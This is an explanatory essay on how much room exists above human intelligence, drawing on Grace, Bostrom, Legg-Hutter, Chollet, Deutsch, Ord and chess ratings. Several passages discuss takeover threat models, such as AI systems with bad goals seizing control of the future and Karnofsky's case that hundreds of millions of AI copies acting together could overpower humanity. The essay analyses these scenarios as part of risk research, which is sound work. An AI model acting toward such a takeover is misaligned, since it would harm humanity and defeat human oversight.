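# How much room there is above human intelligence, and whether a cognitive advantage carries across tasks

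## What does headroom above human intelligence mean?

Headroom, in discussions of artificial intelligence, is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. The wider the gap, the further a machine could in principle outperform people, and if there is no gap, extra intelligence makes no difference to the result. The idea matters mainly because of superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people across virtually all cognitive tasks. Many arguments about the dangers of AI assume that such a system is possible and would be very powerful. Whether that is true depends on how much headroom there is, in which tasks, and how much advantage it would give.

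Writers usually illustrate the premise with human history. In a short 2009 essay, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. In his 2014 book of the same title, he argued that the fate of humankind would depend on a superintelligent machine, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves.

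Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) set out the standard case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, step by step to look for flaws. In her outline, superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, their goals will probably be bad by human standards, and the systems will be superior enough to people to take control of the future. The last step depends on headroom, because an AI can vastly surpass people at a task only if there is ample room above the human level. Grace knew of no argument that had settled how much room there is in the tasks that matter. "My guess is a lot, but it isn't obvious," she wrote. She still thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

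*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence to end in human extinction unless governments step in, treats it as settled that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities and opens its case with that claim. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are at the other end of the debate. *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, a reply to them from AI Futures Project, sums up one of their theses as the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Calling superintelligence impossible is a claim about headroom, while calling it meaningless suggests that intelligence may not be something a machine could simply have more of.

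### Three separate questions

People often conflate three questions about headroom above human intelligence: whether better-than-human performance is possible, whether it is worthwhile, and whether a single ability produces it across many tasks. Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

A dependable forecast of rain for a particular day three months away would be very valuable to farmers, but the atmosphere is chaotic, and Grace expects that AI will probably not forecast much further ahead than people do. Mental arithmetic, by contrast, has vast room for improvement, but there is little reward for improving it.

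For AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, the answer to the first two questions is yes, because it does this better than people and biologists want the results. But it cannot do unrelated work, such as drafting a contract. For that reason, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, excludes it from its definition of superintelligence, along with the Go program AlphaGo. Someone gifted at every sort of puzzle will still only draw at tic-tac-toe against a careful ten-year-old, because general ability cannot raise a score that is already at its maximum.

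The standard risk case holds only if there is room to outperform people at tasks that bring power, and a single system can do so in enough of those tasks together.

### Headroom and payoff

Written as a formula, headroom on a task is

best attainable score − best human score.

Tic-tac-toe has no headroom above human intelligence. After a little practice a person never loses, and perfect play on both sides ends in a draw, so a superintelligence that kept to the rules could do no better against that person than another practised human could. LessWrong's wiki article *Relative ability*, which grades AI systems by comparison with people, would class perfect tic-tac-toe play as "optimal", meaning that nothing could improve on it, but not as superhuman.

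Multiplying large numbers has enormous headroom if the score is speed. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) takes as its unit of computing power a person who needs about 80 seconds to multiply two five-digit numbers. Aaryan Shukla holds the Guinness World Record for *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 5-digit numbers (set of 10)*, with a time of 51.69 seconds in December 2024. That is about five seconds per product, some fifteen times faster than Nordhaus's benchmark person. Shukla's record for the eight-digit version is 2 minutes 35 seconds, three times as long. An ordinary processor core multiplies numbers of either size in one instruction and does a billion or more such multiplications a second, so it is several billion times faster than Shukla. Nordhaus compared whole machines over a century and a half and found that computing had improved on hand calculation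 by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard.

If multiplication is scored on accuracy instead of speed, there is no headroom, because a careful person with a pencil can already get the exact product. Headroom therefore depends on both the task and how it is scored, and a claim that people are "far from the limit" at something is incomplete until the score is clear. The scale matters too, since going from 99% to 100% correct adds one percentage point but eliminates all errors.

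Payoff is what a given level of performance is worth to whoever achieves it. If V(s) is the value of a score s, closing the whole gap is worth V(best attainable score) − V(best human score). This can be small even when the headroom is huge, because V may be nearly flat above the human level. Grace guesses that people who calculate quickly in their heads make more rough estimates in daily life and buy cheaper groceries, but do no better at large financial decisions. Anyone making a large decision will take the few seconds to get out a calculator. The payoff therefore depends on the tools everyone else has. An insurance office in the 1870s, when very few mechanical calculators existed, would have paid Shukla well.

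Computers took on work that nobody would have attempted by hand and made the world much richer, but the value of computing has grown far less than a trillionfold. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested whether rapid growth in computation and AI was about to sharply accelerate economic growth, and concluded that such an acceleration was not near. The tests are more than a decade old and cannot settle what the AI of 2026 will do. For the period they cover, they are a good reason not to infer economic value from performance gains alone.

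A flat curve is one of several possibilities. In a winner-take-all race, finishing a hundredth of a second sooner can win the whole prize, so a small amount of headroom may bring a large payoff. Grace used "headroom" for both the room to improve and the payoff from improving, which is why she found it hard to say whether a contest between evenly matched rivals has a lot of headroom or a little.

The best attainable score is known exactly for a few games, such as checkers, which computers have played perfectly since 2007. For almost everything else, the ceiling is an estimate, and experts can get it wrong even in a game they have studied all their lives. In Go, a stronger player gives a weaker one extra stones as a handicap. A speaker quoted on LessWrong had thought human masters were one or two stones short of perfect play, but raised that estimate to three or four after the masters played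 AlphaGo.

Most of the scores in arguments about AI come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking the answers, so that different systems, or the same system a year apart, face the same task. Nordhaus applied this principle in its simplest form when he counted how many times a machine could complete a given bundle of computations in a given time. The main difficulty is that a test becomes too easy as machines improve. Addition was a sensible test for the machines of 1900 but useless for those of 2000, so he had to chain together a series of harder bundles. AI benchmarks have the same problem, and most also stop at 100%. If the best people get 95 questions right out of 100, the test has only five points of headroom, even if the skill it measures can improve much further. Two systems that both score 100 may also differ greatly in that skill.

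### Better than which people?

The formula also contains a human score, which depends on whom one picks. Grace's "superhuman" system is one somewhat more capable than the most capable person. Genewein and colleagues use the median individual for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system about as intelligent as one human. For superintelligence, they require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. An argument that AI will soon pass the first of these marks is weak evidence that it will soon pass the last.

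Tools also change the human baseline. In 1909 the Burroughs company, which sold adding machines, published a comparison in which a clerk took nine minutes to add up figures by hand and a minute and a half with the machine, a sixfold difference for the same person. Grace gives the example of an AI agent that produced art, which would have been much faster than an artist of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with image generators. If people always get the latest capabilities as tools, an independent AI's lead over a person with tools may never become very large in the tasks that count. That holds only as long as the tools exist and the person using them doesn't slow the work down. Grace also acknowledges that a skill in one's own head is smoother to use than a tool, which matters most for quick, frequent tasks.

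If a human baseline allows any tool, it becomes absurd, because people could match any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by giving their hypothetical experts only the technology and textbooks of 2010.

The gap between the best individual and the best organisation varies from task to task. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace remarks that the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not make the work quick. A machine moderately smarter than von Neumann would outperform every individual on the project, but not the project as a whole. On some other tasks, combining many people's efforts does not help. Suppose several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Unless that problem breaks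 into parts, society as a whole cannot solve it either, and the first AI to do so passes the best person and all of humanity in the same small step.

### Quality, speed and number

A machine can also be better in more than one way. Bostrom's book distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster; a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds working together; and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, Grace's 2014 notes for a reading group on the book, discusses how each kind of improvement would help with a particular job. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Large numbers help when the work divides into parts and communication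 takes little time or effort. Even a clever organisation can be slow if it is big. For example, a retail chain may spend months working out good procedures against theft, but it can respond to a theft in progress only as fast as the nearest employee.

Headroom in quality is the hardest kind to measure because quality, unlike speed and number, has no units, and nobody has a clear idea what it would mean to think twice as well. It is also the kind people usually mean when they speak of a mind far above human level.

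Forecasts about AI tend to combine advantages in ability, speed and number of copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and runs as millions of copies. He adds that the response time of the physical world may limit such an AI.

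AI systems could be very numerous without being more intelligent than people, and one well-known version of the risk case needs only the numbers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposed that AI systems are no more intelligent than people. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on his figures whoever trained the first one could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year, the equivalent of 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These figures rest on a speculative model of how much computing power human-level AI would need, and the copies could overpower humanity only if they acted together. Still, the argument shows that the danger does not have to depend on AI being more intelligent than people. Grace makes a sceptical argument about the same quantity.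 All the world's AI systems could probably not take over if together they amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann, though they probably could if they amounted to a million human civilisations, and where the real figure will fall is an empirical question. Extra copies also do not help with every task; a million of them would play tic-tac-toe no better than one.

### One number or a profile

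Calling a machine "more intelligent" suggests that intelligence is a single quantity, like height. The Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a guide, formally defines such a quantity as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Any such average hides how performance varies across tasks. A system that scores 50 on each of three tests has the same mean as one that scores 90, 50 and 10, but the two would be useful, or dangerous, in quite different situations.

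Real systems look more like the second. LessWrong advises against the term "human-equivalent" because it suggests an AI about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic, a combination nobody should expect. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the first AGI will already be superhuman in many respects, because their definition requires it to reach the human median on most cognitive tasks and AI models are already far above people on some.

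Profiles do have some regularity. If the people or programs that do well on one test tend to do well on others, the scores are correlated, and factor analysis can summarise much of the pattern in a single dimension. Correlation does not establish transfer, which is improvement on one task caused by learning or training on another. Children from good schools may have both larger vocabularies and better algebra, but learning more words will not teach them to solve equations. Correlation is even easier to mistake for transfer in AI. A developer who builds a larger model and trains it on more of everything will see its scores in law, chemistry and programming rise together, even if the training in each subject did nothing for the other two. Testing for transfer requires training a model on one subject alone and then testing it on the others.

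## Do physics, computation or biology set a ceiling near the human level?

A machine can far exceed people only if nothing limits every mind to about the human level. Such a limit might come from physics, which constrains computers as well as brains, or from problems that no method can solve. It might also come from the reasons natural selection stopped enlarging the human brain, if those reasons apply more widely. The physicist David Deutsch and the AI researcher François Chollet have also argued, on different grounds, that people are already at or near that limit.

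### Limits that bind any mind

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that a superintelligence could not escape. Some are close to what people can do now, and others are extremely far beyond it.

Physical law limits the speed of signals, the energy efficiency of computation, the speed at which a given mass can compute and the amount of information that fits in a given space. The brain is far from all of these limits. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, and light travels three million times faster. Landauer's principle puts the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain uses about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that minimum, while its synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) pass perhaps 10¹⁵ signals a second at most. Even if each signal were equivalent to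 a thousand erasures, the brain would still use thousands of times more energy than physics requires. These limits therefore remove one reason for thinking superintelligence impossible, but they do not show that it is achievable, because nobody knows how to build a computer that comes close to them.

Time is a tighter constraint, because some experiments cannot run faster than the thing they study. A cleverer scientist might need fewer trials, or might simulate part of the process, but a trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years. Building things also takes time and energy, and some logically possible arrangements of matter are beyond any builder with finite resources. Human industry seems to be far from the limit on how fast things can be built, since a bacterium can copy itself in twenty minutes, while a chip factory takes years to build.

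No mind can use information it does not have. Measurements have finite precision and cover only a small part of the world, so for some tasks, such as predicting a fair coin toss or forecasting the weather months ahead, the best possible performance is hardly better than a person's. For other tasks, the information exists but people fail to use it. For example, many of the protein sequences and structures AlphaFold learned from had been in public databases for years.

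Computational complexity concerns how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many practical problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, every known method that guarantees the exact answer takes time that grows exponentially in the worst case. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items in the same time. A superintelligence might therefore be barely better than a person with a good computer at solving such problems exactly. But these limits often apply only to the worst case, as Genewein and colleagues point out. Approximate methods can do well with far less computation, and a delivery company, for example, rarely needs the shortest possible route.

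The limits set by computational complexity are also less certain than they look. Most theorists have accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. In 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI produced candidate refutations of it.

The last limits come from logic. Even a superintelligence could not get around them, but they do not mark a boundary near the human level. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Kurt Gödel had already shown that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic and can be listed by a computer, it leaves some truths unprovable. Mathematicians still keep proving things that nobody could prove before, and a machine could prove new theorems much faster than they do without running out.

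Genewein and colleagues warn that their list rarely settles whether a concrete feat is possible. For example, it leaves open whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

### The highest possible score

Another way to look for a ceiling is to ask what would get the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, the weighted average of performance over all computable tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and their formula is

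Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, which is any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The set E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

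K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has low complexity, because a short program can print it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits.

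Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test expect 10 to come next. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong.

This measure has a best possible agent, which Hutter named AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and gives simpler environments more probability by the same 2^(−K(μ)) rule. After each observation it updates those probabilities, then takes the action with the highest expected reward over the future. AIXI gets the highest score by construction, because the score is a weighted average of rewards and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that average. It need not be the best agent in any particular environment, and Genewein and colleagues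 note that a more specialised system may beat it on a given benchmark.

So intelligence in this sense has a maximum, but nobody can say how far below it people are, because no computer can calculate the score or run AIXI. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing which shorter candidates eventually produce the right output and which run forever, and Turing's result rules out a general method for that. Programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in intelligence.

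The score also depends on the choice of "reference machine", which sets the language the programs are written in. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. Agent X earns 0.8 in A and nothing in B, while agent Y earns 0.4 in A and 1 in B. If A takes 3 bits to describe and B takes 5, X scores 0.100 and Y scores 0.081. On another machine the lengths might be swapped, which would reverse the ranking, with X scoring 0.025 and Y scoring 0.138.

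The choice of reference machine hardly matters in many uses of Kolmogorov complexity, since changing it alters the complexity of everything by at most a fixed amount. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice can matter a great deal for AIXI. The paper constructs a reference machine that gives high prior probability to the hypothesis that any departure from a particular routine leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI with that prior follows the routine as long as the reward it expects from doing so is tolerable, so it never learns that the hypothesis is false. One choice of machine can therefore push AIXI's score almost to the minimum, and another can push the score of any computable policy, however stupid, almost to the maximum.

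The machines in these proofs are contrived, and requiring a natural machine might exclude them. Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the universal machine with the fewest internal states. Another idea is to require that a short program on some standard machine can simulate the chosen one, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone then has to choose the standard machine. The formula makes it coherent to speak of minds far more intelligent than people, but it cannot show how much more intelligent they could be.

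### What "no free lunch" rules out

Some writers use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against general superintelligence. In their usual form for learning, the theorems state that all algorithms perform equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. For example, suppose a program has seen the binary digits 0, 0, 0, 0 and must guess the next one. Half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so either guess is right half the time. The same is true after any other opening.

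The theorems imply that no learner can beat another without some assumption about the world. But the real world has regularities that most logically possible worlds lack. A learner whose assumptions fit those regularities better can outperform another at everything people care about, even though it would do worse in worlds that do not exist. If the theorems ruled out a mind generally better than a human one, they would also rule out humans being generally better than mice at science. Legg and Hutter make one such assumption by giving simpler environments more weight.

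### Why brains stopped growing

The evidence from biology is more concrete. Douglas Fox's 2015 Scientific American article *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives reasons why the human brain could not easily become much more powerful. The most obvious is the energy it needs. An adult's brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the calories the body burns at rest, and a newborn's uses 65%. Anthropologists have also wondered whether a larger head could fit through the birth canal of an animal that walks upright.

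Even without those problems, wiring would limit larger brains. In most mammals, nerve cells get bigger as the brain does, so they lie further apart and need longer fibres to connect them, which delays signals. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40%. An elephant's brain is some five million times the size of a honeybee's, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it.

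Primates partly avoid this because most of their nerve cells stay small. A human brain fits 86 billion nerve cells into 1.4 kilograms, whereas a rodent brain with as many would weigh 45 kilograms.

Shrinking the cells and fibres further would not help much, because thinner fibres are noisier. Nerve cells fire when tiny protein gates in their membranes open, and heat alone can open a gate at random. These errors average out in a fibre with many gates, but a very thin fibre has too few. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that fibres become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest fibres in the brain are already close to that and probably misfire about six times a second. If they were slightly thinner, they would misfire more than 100 times a second.

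None of these constraints applies to computers in the same form. Pelvis size and food supply do not limit them, and developers are building data centres that will draw about a gigawatt, fifty million times the power of a brain. Chips also have noise problems at very small sizes, but engineers can switch to a new design or material, whereas evolution had to keep modifying the nerve cell it started with. If the brain stopped improving because of limits that machines do not share, its level is a poor guide to where machines will stop.

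A sceptic could argue from the same facts that natural selection, after improving nervous systems for about 600 million years, perhaps stopped at the human brain because more intelligence was no longer worth having. The article partly supports this. Laughlin and the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian both expect diminishing returns rather than a hard limit on brain function. The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth finds the same basic circuits in bees, octopuses, crows and mammals, which suggests that evolution has reached a design with little left to improve.

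But Balasubramanian's diminishing returns come from adding nerve cells, each of which needs food and wiring, so they could be severe even if the extra intelligence were very valuable. The common circuits show at most that there is a best way to arrange nerve cells. They don't show how intelligent a system built from other parts could be, just as nobody could have inferred the speed of a jet from the fact that birds and bats both fly by flapping.

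There is also some direct evidence on whether energy supply or usefulness limited brain size. Other great apes have 20 to 40 billion nerve cells in their brains and spend up to eight hours a day looking for food. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that cooking let human ancestors get far more energy from the same food, after which their brains grew from perhaps 40 billion cells to 60 billion and then 86 billion. If she is right, a larger brain would have been useful all along, and brains grew as soon as animals could get enough energy to support them. Archaeologists disagree about when regular cooking began, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

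Even a firm finding that the gains from greater intelligence had run out would show only that it had stopped helping hunter-gatherers have more surviving children. Natural selection did not select for the ability to do quantum mechanics.

### How wide is the human range?

Both large and small differences in intelligence between people can be used to argue that there is a lot of room above the human level, which is a reason to be careful with both arguments. If people differ enormously although their brains are nearly identical, a different kind of brain might be much more intelligent still. If people hardly differ, the human range might be a small and unremarkable part of a much longer scale.

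Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defends the second picture. He draws a scale of intelligence on which the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point, with most animals far below them and much room above. On this view, the gap between the two looks large only because people usually compare themselves with one another, and an AI could cross it very quickly.

*The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collects evidence that the range is wide. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. Chess programs took roughly forty years to improve from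 1300 to 2800 on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. Beginners are rated around 800 and the world champion about 2800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range.

This is good evidence against the idea that machines always pass quickly through the human range. However, most of the examples are board games, and all of them predate large language models, which went from weak to expert performance in many written subjects within a few years. The evidence has less bearing on headroom, because AI Impacts compares the human range with the space below it and does not consider how far the scale extends above people. The page also explains that wide variation among people would be unsurprising, because every generation brings new harmful mutations and selection removes them only gradually, so some people will always carry more than others. Similarly, breaking a random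 part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that does not mean the machine is easy to improve.

The two pictures may not conflict, because "wide" and "narrow" depend on the units. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, under which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If a program were rated 800 points above the world champion, the human range from beginner to champion would take up about 70% of the Elo scale from beginner to program. In odds, the champion would be 100,000 times as strong as the beginner and the program 100 times as strong as the champion, so the human range would take up 1%. There is no agreed scale of this kind for intelligence as a whole, so a drawing of Einstein next to the village idiot illustrates a belief about the scale and is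 not evidence for it.

### Chollet's round ball

Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, thinks intelligence has an upper limit and that people are already well on the way to it. In a March 2026 post, which Towell quotes and criticises in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he wrote: "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." The ratio describes how well a mind turns experience into the ability to handle new situations. Improving it is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower, because after a certain point further work makes little difference. He expects machines to be faster and remember more, but thinks people can get most of the same benefit from external tools.

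Chollet has a point that a ratio of this kind cannot grow forever. A learner cannot extract more information from its data than the data contain, and "an IQ of 10,000" has no clear meaning. There is also evidence that people learn efficiently. They solve about 85% of ARC puzzles, each of which shows only a few worked examples of an unfamiliar rule. AI systems once did much worse despite vastly more training data. Their scores have since caught up, but this does not refute Chollet, because his ratio also depends on how much data and computation a system needed to reach those scores.

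The existence of an optimum for learning from data doesn't show that people are near it. The theoretical optimum is Solomonoff induction, the prediction method built into AIXI, and nobody can compute it or measure how far a person is from it. Children learn from few examples, but evolution has already shaped their brains for this world, so their own experience accounts for only part of what they learn.

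Being close to an optimum can also leave room for large practical gains. Ord makes a related point that the average time between failures can grow without limit, even though reliability can never exceed 100%. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed at a 100-step job only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the worker will succeed 90% of the time, and at 99.99%, 99% of the time.

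Towell objects to the part about tools. He argues that a person with a notebook can store 500 variables but still think about only a handful at once, and so can't see any pattern that depends on all 500 together. His example is protein folding, where the shape depends on how very many parts of the molecule interact. Biologists with computers worked on the problem for decades before AlphaFold largely solved it. He also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that the ball is round only in the directions evolution tested. The theorems support the general point that a good learner is good relative to some set of problems, but they cannot show that people do badly on the problems that matter now, for which AlphaFold is better evidence.

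Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is an external tool that people built and use. That is fair for a tool that answers one kind of question. The reply becomes less convincing as the tool does more of the thinking, because at some point the person is accepting its results rather than using it to extend their own reasoning.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argued that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. If so, an AI could never have an idea that people couldn't understand, and there can be "no such thing as a superhuman mind as such".

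Deutsch explained his reasoning about hardware in *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The brain is Turing-complete, meaning it can run any program that any computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can extend. A computer that thinks faster than a brain could also be used to speed up a brain. If a mind needed special hardware to have certain ideas, that hardware would just be another computer, and people could add it to themselves.

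Much of this may be true without putting a ceiling on what AI can do. Universality is common. An old home computer can also run any program if it has enough storage. Universality guarantees that the machine will finish eventually, but not how soon. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out every step of a modern AI's calculations. But if a computer does 10¹⁵ steps in a second, a person doing one step per second would need about 32 million years to do the same work. Deutsch accepts that a human brain could not solve some travelling-salesman problems within the age of the universe.

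Being able to carry out every step of a computation is also not the same as understanding it. The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* gives the example of a child in kindergarten who could learn the symbol manipulations of logic, and so perform any computation, without knowing what it was for. Deutsch would say that a child has the capacity to explain as well as to compute. But then his argument depends on the capacity to explain, and the mathematics of computers does not establish that every person has that capacity without limit.

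Patel challenged Deutsch on this by citing a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of American adults were at the lowest level, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asking whether they could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, such differences come from software, meaning ideas and interests that a person could in principle change. Even if he is right about what people could become, what they can do at the time matters more in competition or conflict.

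The mathematician Olle Häggström made that objection in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. Deutsch had claimed that people and AIs would be equal "in every important sense", and Häggström replied that a robot army able to exterminate humanity would be unequal in at least one important sense. In the comments on the blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (Häggström, 2022), he added that by the same reasoning he could not lose a game of chess to Magnus Carlsen, since he too is a universal explainer. A reader protested that Deutsch had never claimed universality would protect anyone from robots. The reader was right, but this also means that Deutsch's theory gives people little reason to be less worried about robots.

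### The advantages of being digital

Chollet and Deutsch both treat speed and memory as separate from intelligence itself, but these alone may be enough to leave room above the human level. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. An AI can read several books in seconds, think faster or along many lines at once, and keep far more in working memory than a person can. It can also move to better hardware, which a person can't do.

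Copying may be the largest advantage. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start again. Once an AI has learned a job, its owner can copy everything it knows, including its memories, onto as many computers as are available. The copies can then pool what they learn afterwards without having to put it into words, as people do. If a thousand copies work on different cases, developers can average the resulting changes to their internal settings and give every copy the combined result.

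The commenter on Häggström's blog quoted Elliot Temple, a writer who admires Deutsch. Temple accepts that human minds are universal and therefore doubts that an AI could dramatically outthink people. But he thinks an AI with a thousand times the computing power of a brain would be roughly as good as a thousand people working on a problem.

Patel doubts that people could easily give themselves the same advantages. Computers are easy to upgrade, but nobody knows how to add working memory to a living brain. A person who uses an external computer also has to exchange all information with it through eyes, ears, voice and fingers.

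Digital minds have disadvantages too. The kind of analogue computation brains use may in principle be more energy-efficient. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has suggested that people form deep, abstract ideas partly because they communicate slowly, which forces them to compress what they know. A machine that can share everything it knows in full might never need to compress it. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions at least to some degree, but leave open whether that is enough.

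On balance, they doubt that AI will level off around the human level, at least if we count what groups of AI systems can do together. The qualification matters because speed, memory and copying are strong reasons to think that groups of AI systems could outperform groups of people, but weaker reasons to think that any single system would have better ideas.

### Which ceiling would come first?

Arguments about whether intelligence has a ceiling often run together several different ceilings. Ord separates six of them.

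| Where progress could stop | Why |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose a game stacked against it and cannot predict some chaotic systems or other agents |
| Available resources | The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding to others would be slow |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
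| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far below what the same computing power allows |
| Training data | Much knowledge depends on context or is hard to put into words, so the data leave it out |
| Starting point | An AI that improves itself may get stuck because of flaws in the first version |

Only the first of these is a limit on intelligence itself. The noisy nerve fibres and high energy use that held back the brain are limits of its hardware, and different hardware can avoid them. Ord also warns against the opposite mistake. AI systems that improve themselves might stop well short of perfect rationality for one of the other reasons, though people who imagine such systems often assume they would reach it.

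Training data is the most likely reason AI would stall near the human level. Language models learn largely from what people have written, which contains few examples of thinking much better than the best human thinking. Developers have overcome this limit in mathematics and programming by letting models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord notes that performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power. For example, a model can learn from a million failed proofs because a computer can check each one, but no automatic method exists for grading attempts at a peace treaty.

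## How far have machines passed people where performance can be measured?

Machine performance above the human level can be measured most clearly in board games and mathematics, because people can agree on who won a game or whether a proof is correct. Chess has the longest record. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs have improved a great deal since then, but it is hard to say how far ahead of people they are.

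### What a chess rating measures

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two ratings. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5. For a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a lead of 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The first 400 points raise the expected score by 41 percentage points and the next 400 by only eight. Very unequal players seldom meet, so the far end of the curve is partly an assumption. A commenter in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* equates a 99% score with a lead of 677 points, a figure that comes from assuming a bell curve instead.

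A February 2026 game record, Outprep's *Lazavik, Denis vs Carlsen, Magnus* (2026), lists Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, at 2840. That month, CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, rated the program Stockfish 18 at 4103. If these ratings were comparable, Carlsen would be expected to score about one point in 1,400 games against Stockfish. But the CCRL list is for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, and its ratings come from games between programs. Ratings are comparable only among players who play each other or share opponents, and hardly any rated games connect the best programs with people. Nobody doubts that the programs are ahead, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

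Even an exact Elo gap would not show how far a player is from perfect play, because Elo measures the chance of beating particular rivals. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, and a program loses one game in ten to a perfect player and draws the other nine, the perfect player scores 0.55 per game. That corresponds to an Elo lead of only 35 points, which is all the program could gain on that opponent by eliminating every losing mistake.

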